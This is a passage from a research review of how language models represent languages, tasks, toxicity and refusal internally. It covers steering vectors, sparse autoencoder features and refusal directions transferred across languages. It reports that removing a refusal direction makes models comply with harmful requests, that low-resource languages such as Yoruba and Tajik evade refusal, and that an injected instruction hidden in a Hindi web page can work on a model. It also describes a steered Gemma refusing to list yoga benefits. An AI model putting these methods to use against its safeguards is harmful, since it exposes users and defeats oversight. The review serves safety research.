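The last row of the table concerns a second part of the study. A sparse autoencoder approximates a state as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature has one meaning. Fidelity measures how closely the sum matches the original state, where 1 is a perfect match. If "write English" were a single feature, researchers could find it, monitor it and switch it on or off.

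In Gemma, a small set of features did not fully capture the direction from the average failing state to the average successful one. Using the 50 most relevant features, Qian and Scherrer could rebuild 80% of the direction at layer 13, but only 48% at layer 15 and 54% at layer 16, where the direction has its effect. When they added or removed three to seven features per layer that clearly responded to the languages involved, the share of outputs in English stayed at 0 to 5%, compared with 76 to 97% when they inserted the matched, mean or difference vectors. Making the change four times as strong didn't help.

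The result was the reverse for closely related languages. Fifty features at layers 24 and 25 could rebuild 91 to 95% of the direction that separates Nynorsk from Swedish or Ukrainian from Russian, but changing those features did not change the output language. This half of the result is weaker, because copying the entire state changed the language in only 6 to 7% of these cases, so the features had almost no effect to reproduce. The model may store the choice of language at other tokens.

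Neither of the other two models provides conclusive evidence. Sparse features also failed to switch Qwen to English, but Qwen's autoencoder reproduces the model's internal states poorly. Llama's is so inaccurate that Qian and Scherrer did not run the test. The Gemma result is still a reason for caution about using sparse features to monitor safety. A feature that responds to planted instructions in Hindi may not control what the model does with them, and the direction that does control it may not appear among the features.

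A signal can be compact even if it doesn't match a few dictionary entries. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) used prompts with examples such as "water → eau" and no language label, so the model had to infer the target language. Copying full states between prompts with different target languages recovered 72.0% of the gap in accuracy between them. Copying only 92 of the 4,096 directions recovered 40.5%, while copying the other 4,004 recovered 1.0%.

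Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, looked instead for the parts of a model that move states into and out of a shared region. Every layer contains thousands of neurons, each with a fixed vector v that it adds to the state in proportion to its activation α. They scored each neuron by how much closer this brings the state to a target:

score = average of [sim(h + αv, c) − sim(h, c)],

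where h is the state just before the neurons act, sim is cosine similarity and c is the centre of the target region. They took the centre of the shared region to be the average of the states for English sentences and their translations. The "transfer neurons" that move states towards this centre are in the first 20 of the 32 layers, and those that move states back towards a particular language are mostly in the last layer.

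The study covers Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B in Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian. In Llama, switching off the 1,000 highest-scoring inward neurons, 0.2% of the total, sharply reduced how much more similar translations were than unrelated sentences. Switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had little effect.

Tezuka and Inoue also tested Llama on factual questions that it had answered reasonably well. Its average score of about 0.65 fell by 0.49 in Italian and 0.41 in Dutch, but by only 0.15 in Japanese and 0.06 in Korean. They conclude that these neurons are critical for reasoning. The small drop in Korean doesn't fit this well, unless many other neurons serve the same function in Korean or the model relies less on the shared region in that language. The second explanation is plausible, since Japanese and Korean states stay partly separate from English ones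 even in the middle layers. A safety mechanism that depends on the shared region might then work better in Dutch than in Korean, but Tezuka and Inoue didn't test this.

### Tasks as vectors

A concept such as "book" is something the model talks about. An instruction tells it what to do, so experiments on tasks are closer to the question of this report. Most of them use function vectors, which Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024. A function vector comes from the outputs of a model's attention heads, the components in each layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, extracted vectors for translation as follows:

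1. They gave the model prompts with several English words and their French translations, followed by a new English word such as "loan", and recorded each head's average output at the last token.
2. They shuffled the French words in the examples, so that the pairs no longer matched and the model could not infer the task.
3. They ran the model on the shuffled prompts, replaced one head's output at a time with its average from step 1, and measured how much the probability of the right answer, "prêt", went up. If it rises from 0.05 to 0.25, the head's effect is 0.20.
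4. They added up the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects. The sum is the function vector.

Adding this vector to the internal state makes the model more likely to translate a word even when the prompt contains no examples.

Laiyk and colleagues built vectors from English–French, English–German and English–Spanish word pairs in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model from Cohere. They tested the vectors on 120 English words and ten target languages, including Hindi, Arabic and Japanese. In all ten languages, the vectors on average moved the correct translation up the model's ranking of possible next tokens. For "password" in Gemma, the tokens that gained most included Spanish "contraseña" and Russian "пароль". Six to eight of the ten most important attention heads were the same whichever target language the examples used. When the researchers removed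 a vector's direction from the model's internal states, translation got worse in other target languages too, while scores on unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1 or 2 points.

A higher rank doesn't mean the model answers correctly, though. According to the paper, a token that moves from rank 10,000 to 5,000 counts as a large improvement but is still far from being the model's output. English was also the source language throughout, so the study doesn't show that a vector built from, say, Hindi–French pairs would work for English words.

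In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) studied how models translate whole sentences, and looked separately for the attention heads that select the target language and those that preserve the meaning. They tested Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama models of up to 27 billion parameters on translation between English and ten languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Wolof. To find the language heads, they replaced the example translations with correct translations in other languages. To find the meaning heads, they replaced them with unrelated sentences in the right language. Each role depended mainly on 5 to 10 heads, and the two sets hardly overlapped. Adding the average outputs of about 1% of the heads for each role made Gemma-3-12B translate about as well as an explicit instruction did.

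Vectors for preserving meaning worked about as well when taken from another language pair, and their cosine similarities across pairs were mostly 0.7 to 0.9. Vectors for the target language were similar mainly when the target was the same. For Wolof, similarities were about 0.3 lower in both sets, and translations were poor. When the researchers disabled the language heads, Gemma still wrote in English but could not stay in any other target language, which agrees with the default to English that Qian and Scherrer found.

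This experiment also shows how much the logit lens can miss. In Gemma-3-4B, the language vectors decoded to fitting words, such as "Québec" for French, but the vectors for preserving meaning decoded to a jumble of tokens in many scripts, even though they encode half of the task.

In *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested function vectors on emotion detection, a less mechanical task than translation. They built the vectors from labelled examples in English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and applied each one in all five languages. With an ordinary instruction and no examples, Qwen3-8B scored 36.4 on English texts by macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises missed and false labels. Adding the English vector raised the score to 53.7, and adding the Spanish one raised it to 54.4. On Chinese texts,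 the score rose from 18.4 to between 43 and 45, whichever language the vector came from.

The gains were even larger when the list of possible answers also contained colours and nations. The Spanish vector raised the score on English texts from 0.6 to 50.2. Much of this gain probably comes from the model choosing the right kind of label. For the sentence "My heart dropped and I just replied 'No'", the model answered "yellow" without the vector and "fear" with it. When the prompt contained five examples, adding a vector from the same language as the examples raised the score in 21 of 25 language combinations and slightly lowered it in the other four.

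Xue and colleagues attribute the transfer to a shared direction because vectors from different languages had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B. These similarities are weaker evidence than the scores. A function vector is a sum of the heads' average outputs with nothing subtracted, so anything the heads output regardless of the task makes all such vectors look alike, just as a common offset does for internal states. Lasnier and colleagues checked for this by comparing their vectors with the same heads' average output on ordinary web text, and found a similarity close to zero for the vectors that preserve meaning.

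Researchers can also shift the language without changing the task. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) tested this on three instruction-tuned models and 19 languages by adding the average difference between English internal states and those of another language. This improved accuracy when the examples and the question were in different languages.

### From performing a task to obeying an instruction

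In nearly all of these experiments, the model inferred the task from examples, but models seem to process examples and instructions partly with different components. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors for about 50 tasks, both from examples such as "Japan → Tokyo" and from written instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". The 20 most important attention heads for each kind of vector had only 4 in common in Llama-3.1-8B and 7 in Llama-3.2-3B. The vectors from instructions worked much better in models that had gone through assistant training. Evidence that vectors from examples transfer between languages therefore doesn't show that vectors from instructions would too.

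Assistant training can improve performance across languages without improving it much in English. In *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked models questions in 11 other languages about English texts. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.0 on average and the instruction-tuned version scored 72.1. For English questions, the score rose only from 76.0 to 77.9. Using estimates of how much each layer draws on each part of the prompt, they conclude that models learn to encode the question before assistant training and learn to retrieve the answer during it. These estimates don't involve changing any internal states. Meta's assistant training also wasn't limited to English, so the result doesn't show what English training alone would do.

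In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) come closest to identifying a direction for an instruction. They added a demand for valid JSON (a data format) to requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" and measured how the demand changed the model's internal state. They averaged this change over many requests and scaled it to a standard length to get a steering vector for that instruction. In four models of up to 9 billion parameters, adding such vectors when the request lacked the instruction raised the share of outputs that met it from around 10% to around 30%. When the prompt included the instruction, the models already complied in 60 to 90% of cases, and steering helped two of the four. Some instructions demanded an answer in Hindi or Urdu, but the researchers built the vectors from English requests.

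No published study seems to have taken a vector like this from instructions in one language and tested it on prompts in another. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues come closest in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026). They built one vector from English prompts with and without a phrase such as "Be concise", and others for nine output languages, including German, Arabic and Korean. When they added one vector of each kind to Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, each at the layer where it worked best, the models could give short answers in the chosen language. In one of their successful examples, the model answered a question about vaccination briefly, though in ungrammatical German. The combination became less reliable at later layers, where the two vectors pointed in more similar directions. The conciseness vector can thus affect non-English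 output, but because all the prompts were in English, the experiment doesn't show whether a Hindi request to be brief produces the same vector.

Even a vector that passed that test would not represent the decision to obey an instruction. The JSON vector decodes to tokens such as "JSON", so it mainly represents what the instruction asks for. Adding it also produces the behaviour when nobody has given the instruction, which bypasses the model's decision about whether to obey, and that decision is what matters in prompt injection. A model could represent the request in the comment on the Hindi web page identically in both languages and still obey it only in Hindi.

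*Who is In Charge?* (2025) gives an example of how steering can make that decision less clear. The system prompt required French and the user demanded English. Without steering, the model wrote its blog post in French. With steering, it wrote in English that it could only respond in French. When the two languages were swapped, the model began in French with or without steering.

To isolate obedience, researchers would need prompts that use the same sentence in two roles, once as a command from someone entitled to give it and once as text to summarise or translate. They could compute the difference between the model's internal states for the two English versions, then add it to the model's states on Hindi prompts or remove it from them. If this made the model follow or ignore many different Hindi instructions, that would be evidence of a shared mechanism. *IndicIFEval* (2026) found that models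 follow simple, checkable instructions less reliably in 14 Indian languages than in English, with a narrower gap in Hindi. Behavioural results like these can't show on their own whether the mechanism is shared, because a model can fail by misunderstanding the instruction, not treating it as binding, or being unable to produce the required text.

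## Sparse features: which ones fire in every language and which in only one

A steering vector for an instruction contains everything that changed when researchers added the instruction to the prompt, including its topic, its wording and perhaps the fact that it is a command. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these into individual features. If they succeed, researchers can list the features that are active when a model reads an insult in English, do the same for Hindi, and count the features on both lists.

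### From an internal state to a list of features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the internal states of a finished model. Its encoder gives every feature i in a large dictionary an activation

f_i = max(0, w_i·h + b_i),

where h is the internal state, w_i a list of weights and b_i a constant. A feature "fires" if its activation is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the state from the features' directions d_i, which have length 1:

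ĥ = c + f_1·d_1 + f_2·d_2 + …,

where c is a constant vector. Whatever the sum misses, h − ĥ, is the reconstruction error. Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to make

|h − ĥ|² + λ·(f_1 + f_2 + …)

as small as possible. The part after the plus sign makes every activation costly, so only a few features fire at a time, and λ sets how costly. Many newer autoencoders instead keep a fixed number of the largest activations, such as 50, and set the rest to zero.

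Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on each token.

Suppose a toy model represents each text as a state of two numbers, with an English insult at (3, 0) and its Hindi translation at (3, 2). The dictionary has three features: "insult" with direction (1, 0), "Hindi text" with direction (0, 1) and "praise" with direction (−1, 0). The encoder's weights equal these directions, each b_i is −0.5, and c is zero. On the Hindi state, the activations are 2.5, 1.5 and 0, so the rebuilt state is (2.5, 1.5) and the error is (0.5, 0.5). On the English state, only "insult" fires.

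The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For the lists {insult, Hindi text} and {insult}, the index is 1/2. The index can look low even when the lists share many features. Two lists of ten features with five in common have an index of 5/15, or 0.33.

### Features that many languages share

The most systematic evidence for shared features concerns grammar. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They also trained probes for properties such as number, gender and tense in 23 languages, including Hindi but not Yoruba. For each probe, they estimated how much each sparse feature contributed to the probe's score and kept the 32 most influential.

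For the same property, the lists from different languages overlapped by up to 50%, or about 21 shared features for two lists of 32. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The lists for different properties shared only 13.9% of their features on average, which suggests that features that matter for any grammatical property account for only part of the overlap between languages.

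Removing every feature that was on the lists of at least two languages lowered the average performance of Llama's probes to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of them lowered it to 64%, so that quarter accounts for most of the effect. However, probe scores can't show whether the model itself uses these features.

Brinkmann and colleagues set a single feature to a multiple of its usual maximum while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, gender or number of the translation and seldom affected the other properties. For some properties, one feature was often not enough, and the researchers had to tune the strength for each property and language. They also noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe did not have a similar effect on the model's output.

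The evidence for more specific concepts comes from larger models but covers fewer cases. *Scaling Monosemanticity* tests a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in six languages other than English, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. In every language, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature. The test used a hand-picked feature for a famous landmark, and the paper calls it a basic check. It provides little evidence about how reliably features for more abstract concepts, such as deception, fire in other languages.

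In 2025, Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, also shares features across English, French and Chinese. The researchers traced how the model works out the opposite of "small" in each language. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that approximates what the layers compute instead of rebuilding a state. Of 27 features they classed as multilingual, 20 fired in all three languages, but only 10 had enough influence in all three to remain in the simplified diagrams of the computation.

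They then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, and the model produced a synonym in the language of each prompt. The features had to be six times as strong as normal, but the answer changed at roughly the same strength in all three languages, about four times normal. By contrast, Aziz and colleagues needed a larger addition to trigger refusal in lower-resource languages. English, French and Chinese all have plenty of training text, so the antonym experiment does not show whether low-resource languages would need stronger features.

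Feature sharing across languages does not seem to depend on English dominating the training data. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trained models on different proportions of English and found shared features even when no language dominated. Individual neurons show a similar split between language and meaning. For the antonym task in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found hundreds of neurons that strongly encode the language, with a large peak in the final layers. Only tens encode the word's meaning or the requested relation, and these are in the early and middle layers.

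### Features that belong to one language

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features specific to one language. They scored each feature by its average activation in one language minus its average in the others. If a feature averages 6 on Korean text and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on text in three other languages, its score for Korean is 6 − 0.3 = 5.7. They tested Gemma 2 at 2 and 9 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B in ten languages, including Arabic and Thai but not Hindi. In most languages, one feature scored far above the rest.

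These features respond to context as well as to the words of their language. After a Spanish beginning, a French or Korean noun activated the Spanish feature more, and the feature of its own language less, than it did by itself. The effect was larger for French than for Korean. In a prompt that mixes two languages, the model's representation of a word's language therefore depends partly on the surrounding text.

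Deng and colleagues next removed the directions of a language's top two features from the model's internal states. The model became much worse at predicting text in that language and only slightly worse at predicting text in others. However, the features weren't entirely specific to one language. In six layers of the smaller Gemma model, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish. Removing the French features made predictions of Spanish text noticeably worse in some layers but barely affected Japanese.

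The researchers also tried to make the models continue a text in a different language. They used an ordinary steering vector to change the language, and used sparse features only to choose where to add it, which was at tokens where features of the original language fired. In 21 of 27 combinations of model and language, this worked better than adding the vector at every token, although it also involved three layers instead of one.

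In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) identified language-specific features by how often they fire instead of how strongly. Their main model was Llama-3.2-1B, and their 15 languages included Hindi. A feature counted as specific to a language if it fired on more than 10% of that language's tokens, in at least 98% of its example texts, and less than half as often in every other language. A feature that fires on 40% of Russian tokens and 15% of Bulgarian ones could therefore still count as Russian.

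Only 540 of about two million features met these conditions, most of them in the middle and late layers. Features common to 9 to 15 languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers. The features that failed the conditions may not all be shared, because the conditions also exclude language-specific features that fire rarely. A feature that responds only to a particular Hindi threat, for example, would fire on far fewer than a tenth of Hindi tokens.

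Suppressing a language's features made the model worse at predicting that language, with relatively little effect on others. Activating them could move the output towards that language. Qian and Scherrer could not switch Gemma-3-4B to English this way, but they changed a few features per layer in a model that was translating into another language. Andrylie and colleagues changed features in many layers at once and gave the model no prompt, so it was not already working in another language.

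*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), a collection of autoencoders from the developers of the Qwen models, uses a Chinese feature to reduce how often models slip into Chinese in the middle of an answer in another language. The feature's activation rises over the tokens before such a slip, and removing its direction just beforehand makes the slip less likely. The Qwen Team also fine-tuned models with a penalty on this feature outside Chinese text. In one comparison, the share of answers with unwanted Chinese fell from 0.81% to 0.22% in Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 0.96% to 0.66% in Qwen3-8B.

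### How the dictionary affects the count

Measured overlap depends on the autoencoder as well as the model. In the toy example, "insult" was a shared feature because the autoencoder's dictionary happened to have separate entries for insults and for Hindi. Another dictionary could have one feature for English insults, along (1, 0), and one for Hindi insults, along (3, 2). Each state would then need only one feature, and the Jaccard index would fall from 0.5 to 0 for the same model.

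Training can favour the second dictionary. Separate features for "insult" and "Hindi text" need activations of 3 and 2, a total of 5, to rebuild (3, 2) exactly. The combined feature needs only 3.6, the length of the vector, so it incurs a smaller activation penalty. A large dictionary has more room for such combinations. A small one may instead merge insults and threats into one broad feature, which would then fire in two languages even if the model distinguishes them. Comparing overlap between dictionaries of different sizes is therefore risky.

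The text used to train the autoencoder also affects how much overlap a study finds. Brinkmann and colleagues trained theirs on 250 million tokens of mostly English text, though they checked that it could reconstruct internal states from other languages. The public autoencoders for Gemma 2, which both studies of language-specific features used, were also trained mainly on English text. Such an autoencoder is unlikely to learn a separate feature for a Hindi slur. It may represent the slur with features learned from English, which exaggerates the overlap, or leave it in the reconstruction error, which no overlap count includes. In Claude 3 Sonnet, that error could contain up to 35% of the variance in the internal states.

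### Toxic text in 13 languages

*Qwen-Scope* also includes a test more directly related to safety, with about 5,000 texts per language, labelled toxic or clean, in English, German, Spanish, French, Italian, Russian, Ukrainian, Tatar, Arabic, Amharic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. The models are the base versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, before any assistant training.

The Qwen Team built its detector in three steps, separately for each layer:

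1. They recorded which features fired anywhere in each of 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts.
2. They scored every feature by the share of toxic texts on which it fired minus the share of clean ones. A feature that fires on 70% of toxic texts and 5% of clean ones scores 0.65.
3. They kept up to ten of the highest-scoring features and classified a new text as toxic if any of them fired on any token.

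They tested the detector on 500 toxic and 500 clean texts. In English, it reached an F1 above 0.90 in both models at the best layer. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are toxic) and recall (the share of toxic texts that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

A detector can reach an F1 of 0.67 on this test by flagging every text as toxic. Half of the texts are toxic, so its precision would be 0.5 and its recall would be 1.

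The Qwen Team found the ten most toxic-biased features in each language and computed the Jaccard index for every pair of languages. Overlap peaked in the middle layers. It was highest among European languages and much lower between distant languages. It was somewhat higher in the 8-billion-parameter model, although its dictionary has about 64,000 features and the smaller model's has about 32,000. The index is coarse with lists this short, since going from five shared features to six raises it from 0.33 to 0.43.

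Overlap alone doesn't show whether a detector works across languages, so the study also applied the features found in English to the other languages unchanged. They worked well in several European languages, including Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. They transferred better and more consistently in the larger model. The shared features help classify Russian text, which is in a different script, so they detect more than English swear words.

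*Qwen-Scope* attributes the decline to linguistic distance, but the results can't separate distance from amount of training data, because Amharic is distant from English and also has far less text on the web. Differences in the content of the texts could also contribute. If toxic English texts were mostly swearing and Chinese ones mostly contempt for some group, the top features would differ even in a model that represented swearing and contempt the same way in both languages.

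The rule for firing could also miss a real signal. If Amharic text lowers the relevant values, a feature may never fire even though those values are still higher for toxic texts than for clean ones, as with a probe whose cut-off doesn't suit Hindi. The simplest way to build a detector may be to search for features again in each language. With a tenth of the labelled texts, the Qwen Team kept about 99% of the detector's performance, averaged over the 13 languages.

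### From toxicity to refusal

Toxic text isn't the same as a harmful request, since an insult may not ask for anything and a question about how to make a nerve agent can be polite. The toxicity features also come from base models, so they can't show what safety training added. At most, they show that models have some shared features for harmful language before developers train them to refuse.

The Qwen Team used sparse features in safety training but did not compare languages. They looked for safety-relevant features that existing training examples never activated, and generated new examples to activate them. With 4,000 real and 4,000 generated examples, Qwen3-8B handled 77.75% of test prompts correctly, compared with 72% when the generated examples did not target particular features. Refusals of harmless prompts fell from 36% to 20.5%, which accounts for all of the gain, while successful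 attacks rose from 20% to 24%. In principle, developers could use the same method to find features that Hindi requests activate but English training examples don't.

Studies of refusal suggest that some refusal features may depend heavily on wording. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched for refusal features in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B using an English request for help with hacking and the reply "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist". It kept only the hidden states at the reply's tokens. A feature found this way might therefore represent the decision to refuse or merely an English apology.

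*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) decomposes a refusal direction into features for hedging, official language, politeness, apology and the usual opening of a refusal. Only the last of these writes the token that has the causal effect. If that feature is tied to English words, a Hindi refusal would need a different one, even if the model uses the same features to detect harm in both languages.

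*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reads the model's internal state just before it begins to answer, so the wording of the reply doesn't affect the measurement. It compares harmful prompts that the model refused with harmless prompts that it answered, and asks which features different categories of refusal share. The same comparison would work for languages. Researchers could take the features that separate refused from answered requests in English, see which of them fire on the Hindi translations, and switch those off to see whether the model stops refusing in Hindi. None of these three experiments did this. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) addresses the related question of how far safety and language identity are entangled inside a model.

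Detecting prompt injections would require a different kind of feature. The request for the user's contacts in the Hindi web page's comment contains no toxic words, so toxicity features would probably not fire on it. The grammar, antonym and toxicity experiments included no planted instructions and did not test whether any feature distinguishes a command in a web page from the same command typed by the user.

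## Refusal directions taken from one language and applied in another

To test whether two languages share a representation of refusal, researchers take a refusal direction from one language and see whether adding or removing it changes how often the model refuses in the other. This is a more direct test than a list of sparse features provides.

### Computing and adding a refusal direction

Most of these studies use the difference-in-means direction,

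r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless,

where the two terms are the model's average internal states on harmful and on harmless prompts, at the same layer and the same token, shortly before the model begins its reply. For a Thai direction, both sets of prompts are in Thai.

Steering by addition replaces each state h at that layer with h + α·r, where α sets the strength. Suppose a toy model's states average (4, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones, so r = (3, 0). With α = 1, a harmless prompt's state of (1, 2) becomes (4, 2), whose first number is typical of a harmful prompt.

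Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested refusal directions in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction made the models answer many harmful requests that they normally refused. All the prompts were in English, so the results don't show whether the direction represents refusal in general or only refusal of English requests.

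### Fourteen languages

Wang and colleagues took up that question with PolyRefuse, a dataset they made by running the same kind of English prompts through Google Translate into 13 other languages. The test set has 572 harmful prompts per language. To grade a reply, they translated it back into English and had WildGuard, an automatic safety classifier, decide whether the model had refused or complied. Before any intervention, the harmful compliance rates (in %) in some of the languages were:

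| | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 11.9 | 10.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 14.9 | 21.0 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

The study calls a language "safety-aligned" for a model if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it, but it applies the term loosely. Its table flags compliance rates above 10%, and Qwen exceeds that in ten of the 14 languages, including German, Chinese and Thai, which the study treats as safety-aligned. In practice, the label mainly separates Yoruba from the other languages.

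Removing the English refusal direction raised compliance in every language, in models from the Yi, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In Yoruba, Gemma-2-9B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 57% to 87%. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well as the English one, and those from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred widely. Wang and colleagues therefore call the refusal direction universal across safety-aligned languages rather than centred on English. Only the Yoruba direction transferred poorly, though it did somewhat better in Gemma, the model that refuses most often in Yoruba.

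Removing the English direction from Llama cut its refusal rate from 99% to 2% but barely changed its score on a general knowledge test (68.5 before, 68.0 after), so a general breakdown of the model would not explain the loss of refusals. Removing either of two other difference vectors, taken from other points in the model, had less effect, leaving the refusal rate at 100% for one and 55% for the other.

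Complying doesn't always produce a harmful reply, though. The altered Gemma, when asked in Korean for a campaign to shame overweight people, wrote a campaign that encouraged people to feel good about their bodies. Wang and colleagues say such replies are a fairly small share of the total.

Adding a direction is the more useful test for anyone who wants to protect users. Adding directions from English, German or Thai reduced compliance with harmful requests to near zero in most languages, but the English direction lowered Gemma's compliance rate in Yoruba only from 58% to 28%. These figures cover only harmful prompts, and a model can reach zero by refusing everything, as the yoga example suggests.

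### Parallel directions, blurred groups

Wang and colleagues explain the transfer geometrically. They compared each language's refusal direction with the difference vectors of the other languages at every layer. Cosine similarity was consistently high around the layers where the direction had its strongest effect (about layer 12 in Llama and layers 19 to 23 in Gemma).

If the directions are so similar, something else must explain why refusal rates differ. The study's answer is that harmful and harmless prompts are less clearly separated outside English. It measures this with the silhouette score. For one prompt, the score is

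s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance from its state to the others in its own group (harmful or harmless) and b is the average distance to the other group. A harmful prompt that is 2 units from other harmful prompts and 4 from harmless ones scores (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5. If both distances are equal, it scores 0. The score for a language is the average over all prompts.

In Llama, English scored 0.50, while German, Thai and Chinese scored 0.22 to 0.24. Harmful prompts that the model answered lay between the two groups. When the researchers shifted such prompts away from the answered ones and towards the refused ones, the models again refused most of them, with compliance falling from 100% to between 0 and 25%, depending on the model and language.

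However, the silhouette scores don't predict refusal rates well. Yoruba scored 0.32 in Llama, higher than German, yet Llama answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% of those in German. Qwen shows the same reversal. Wang and colleagues attribute this to harmful Yoruba prompts forming a compact group that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones. Short distances within a group (a) raise the score even if the distance to the other group (b) is also small. Researchers disagree about whether the model fails to detect the harm in such prompts or detects it but doesn't refuse.

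Poor translation could explain part of the Yoruba result. The researchers translated the prompts back into English and measured how close the results were in meaning to the originals. Dutch scored 91 out of 100 and Yoruba 72, the lowest of the 11 languages reported, so some Yoruba prompts may no longer have asked for anything clearly harmful.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Anastasiia Ivanova's *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* tests whether Yoruba is typical by adding Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik (a close relative of Persian) to PolyRefuse and repeating the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B. Without intervention, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Ivanova therefore replaces the division into aligned and misaligned languages with three levels: safety-aligned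 (English), partially aligned (Belarusian) and strongly misaligned (Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba).

High starting rates make the removal test hard to read. After removal of the English direction, compliance reached 0.998 in Belarusian and 0.991 in Tajik, but Tajik had started at 0.920 and could hardly rise. Ivanova corrects for this with a normalised effect:

Δ = (after − before) / (1 − before).

The denominator is the largest possible increase. For Belarusian, Δ = (0.998 − 0.247)/(1 − 0.247) = 0.751/0.753, or just under 1, so the removal eliminated almost all remaining refusals. For Tajik, it is (0.991 − 0.920)/(1 − 0.920) = 0.89. A value of 0 means no change, and a negative one means that the model refused more often than before. The full set of values, calculated from the published compliance rates, is:

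| Direction taken from | Applied in English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The Belarusian results extend the universality claim to a language in which the model refuses only three quarters of harmful requests. The Bashkir and Tajik directions do far worse and fail even in their own languages. Ivanova concludes that directions from strongly misaligned languages do not reliably change refusal in any language. This conclusion is a little too strong, because removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 0.247 to 0.719 in Belarusian and from 0.049 to 0.332 in English, and both changes are far larger than sampling error.

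The normalised effect also exaggerates small changes when compliance is already near 100%. One percentage point of compliance changes Δ by about 0.01 in Belarusian but by 0.125 in Tajik. The large value for Bashkir, −1.30, corresponds to a fall in compliance from 88% to 72%. The Belarusian direction's effect of 0.13 on Bashkir is within sampling error.

Adding the English refusal direction avoids the ceiling, because a compliance rate of 0.92 has plenty of room to fall. Compliance dropped from 0.25 to 0.01 in Belarusian, from 0.88 to 0.41 in Bashkir and from 0.92 to 0.43 in Tajik. Ivanova rightly describes the last two as partial effects, but the direction still more than halved compliance in both languages. The model can therefore refuse in Bashkir and Tajik, though the prompts alone rarely make it do so.

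These results come from one model and machine translations. Ivanova, who is not a native speaker of the three languages tested, checked the translations using Russian, Turkish and Persian, and is least confident about the Bashkir ones. WildGuard's classifications of replies in these languages are also uncertain, because it may count a confused or evasive reply as compliance. In Belarusian, the model complied with about 24% of harmful prompts, and 16% counted as successful attacks under a stricter measure. Removing the English refusal direction raised these figures to 99% and 91%, so the main Belarusian result does not depend on which measure is used.

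### Why the Bashkir and Tajik directions are poor

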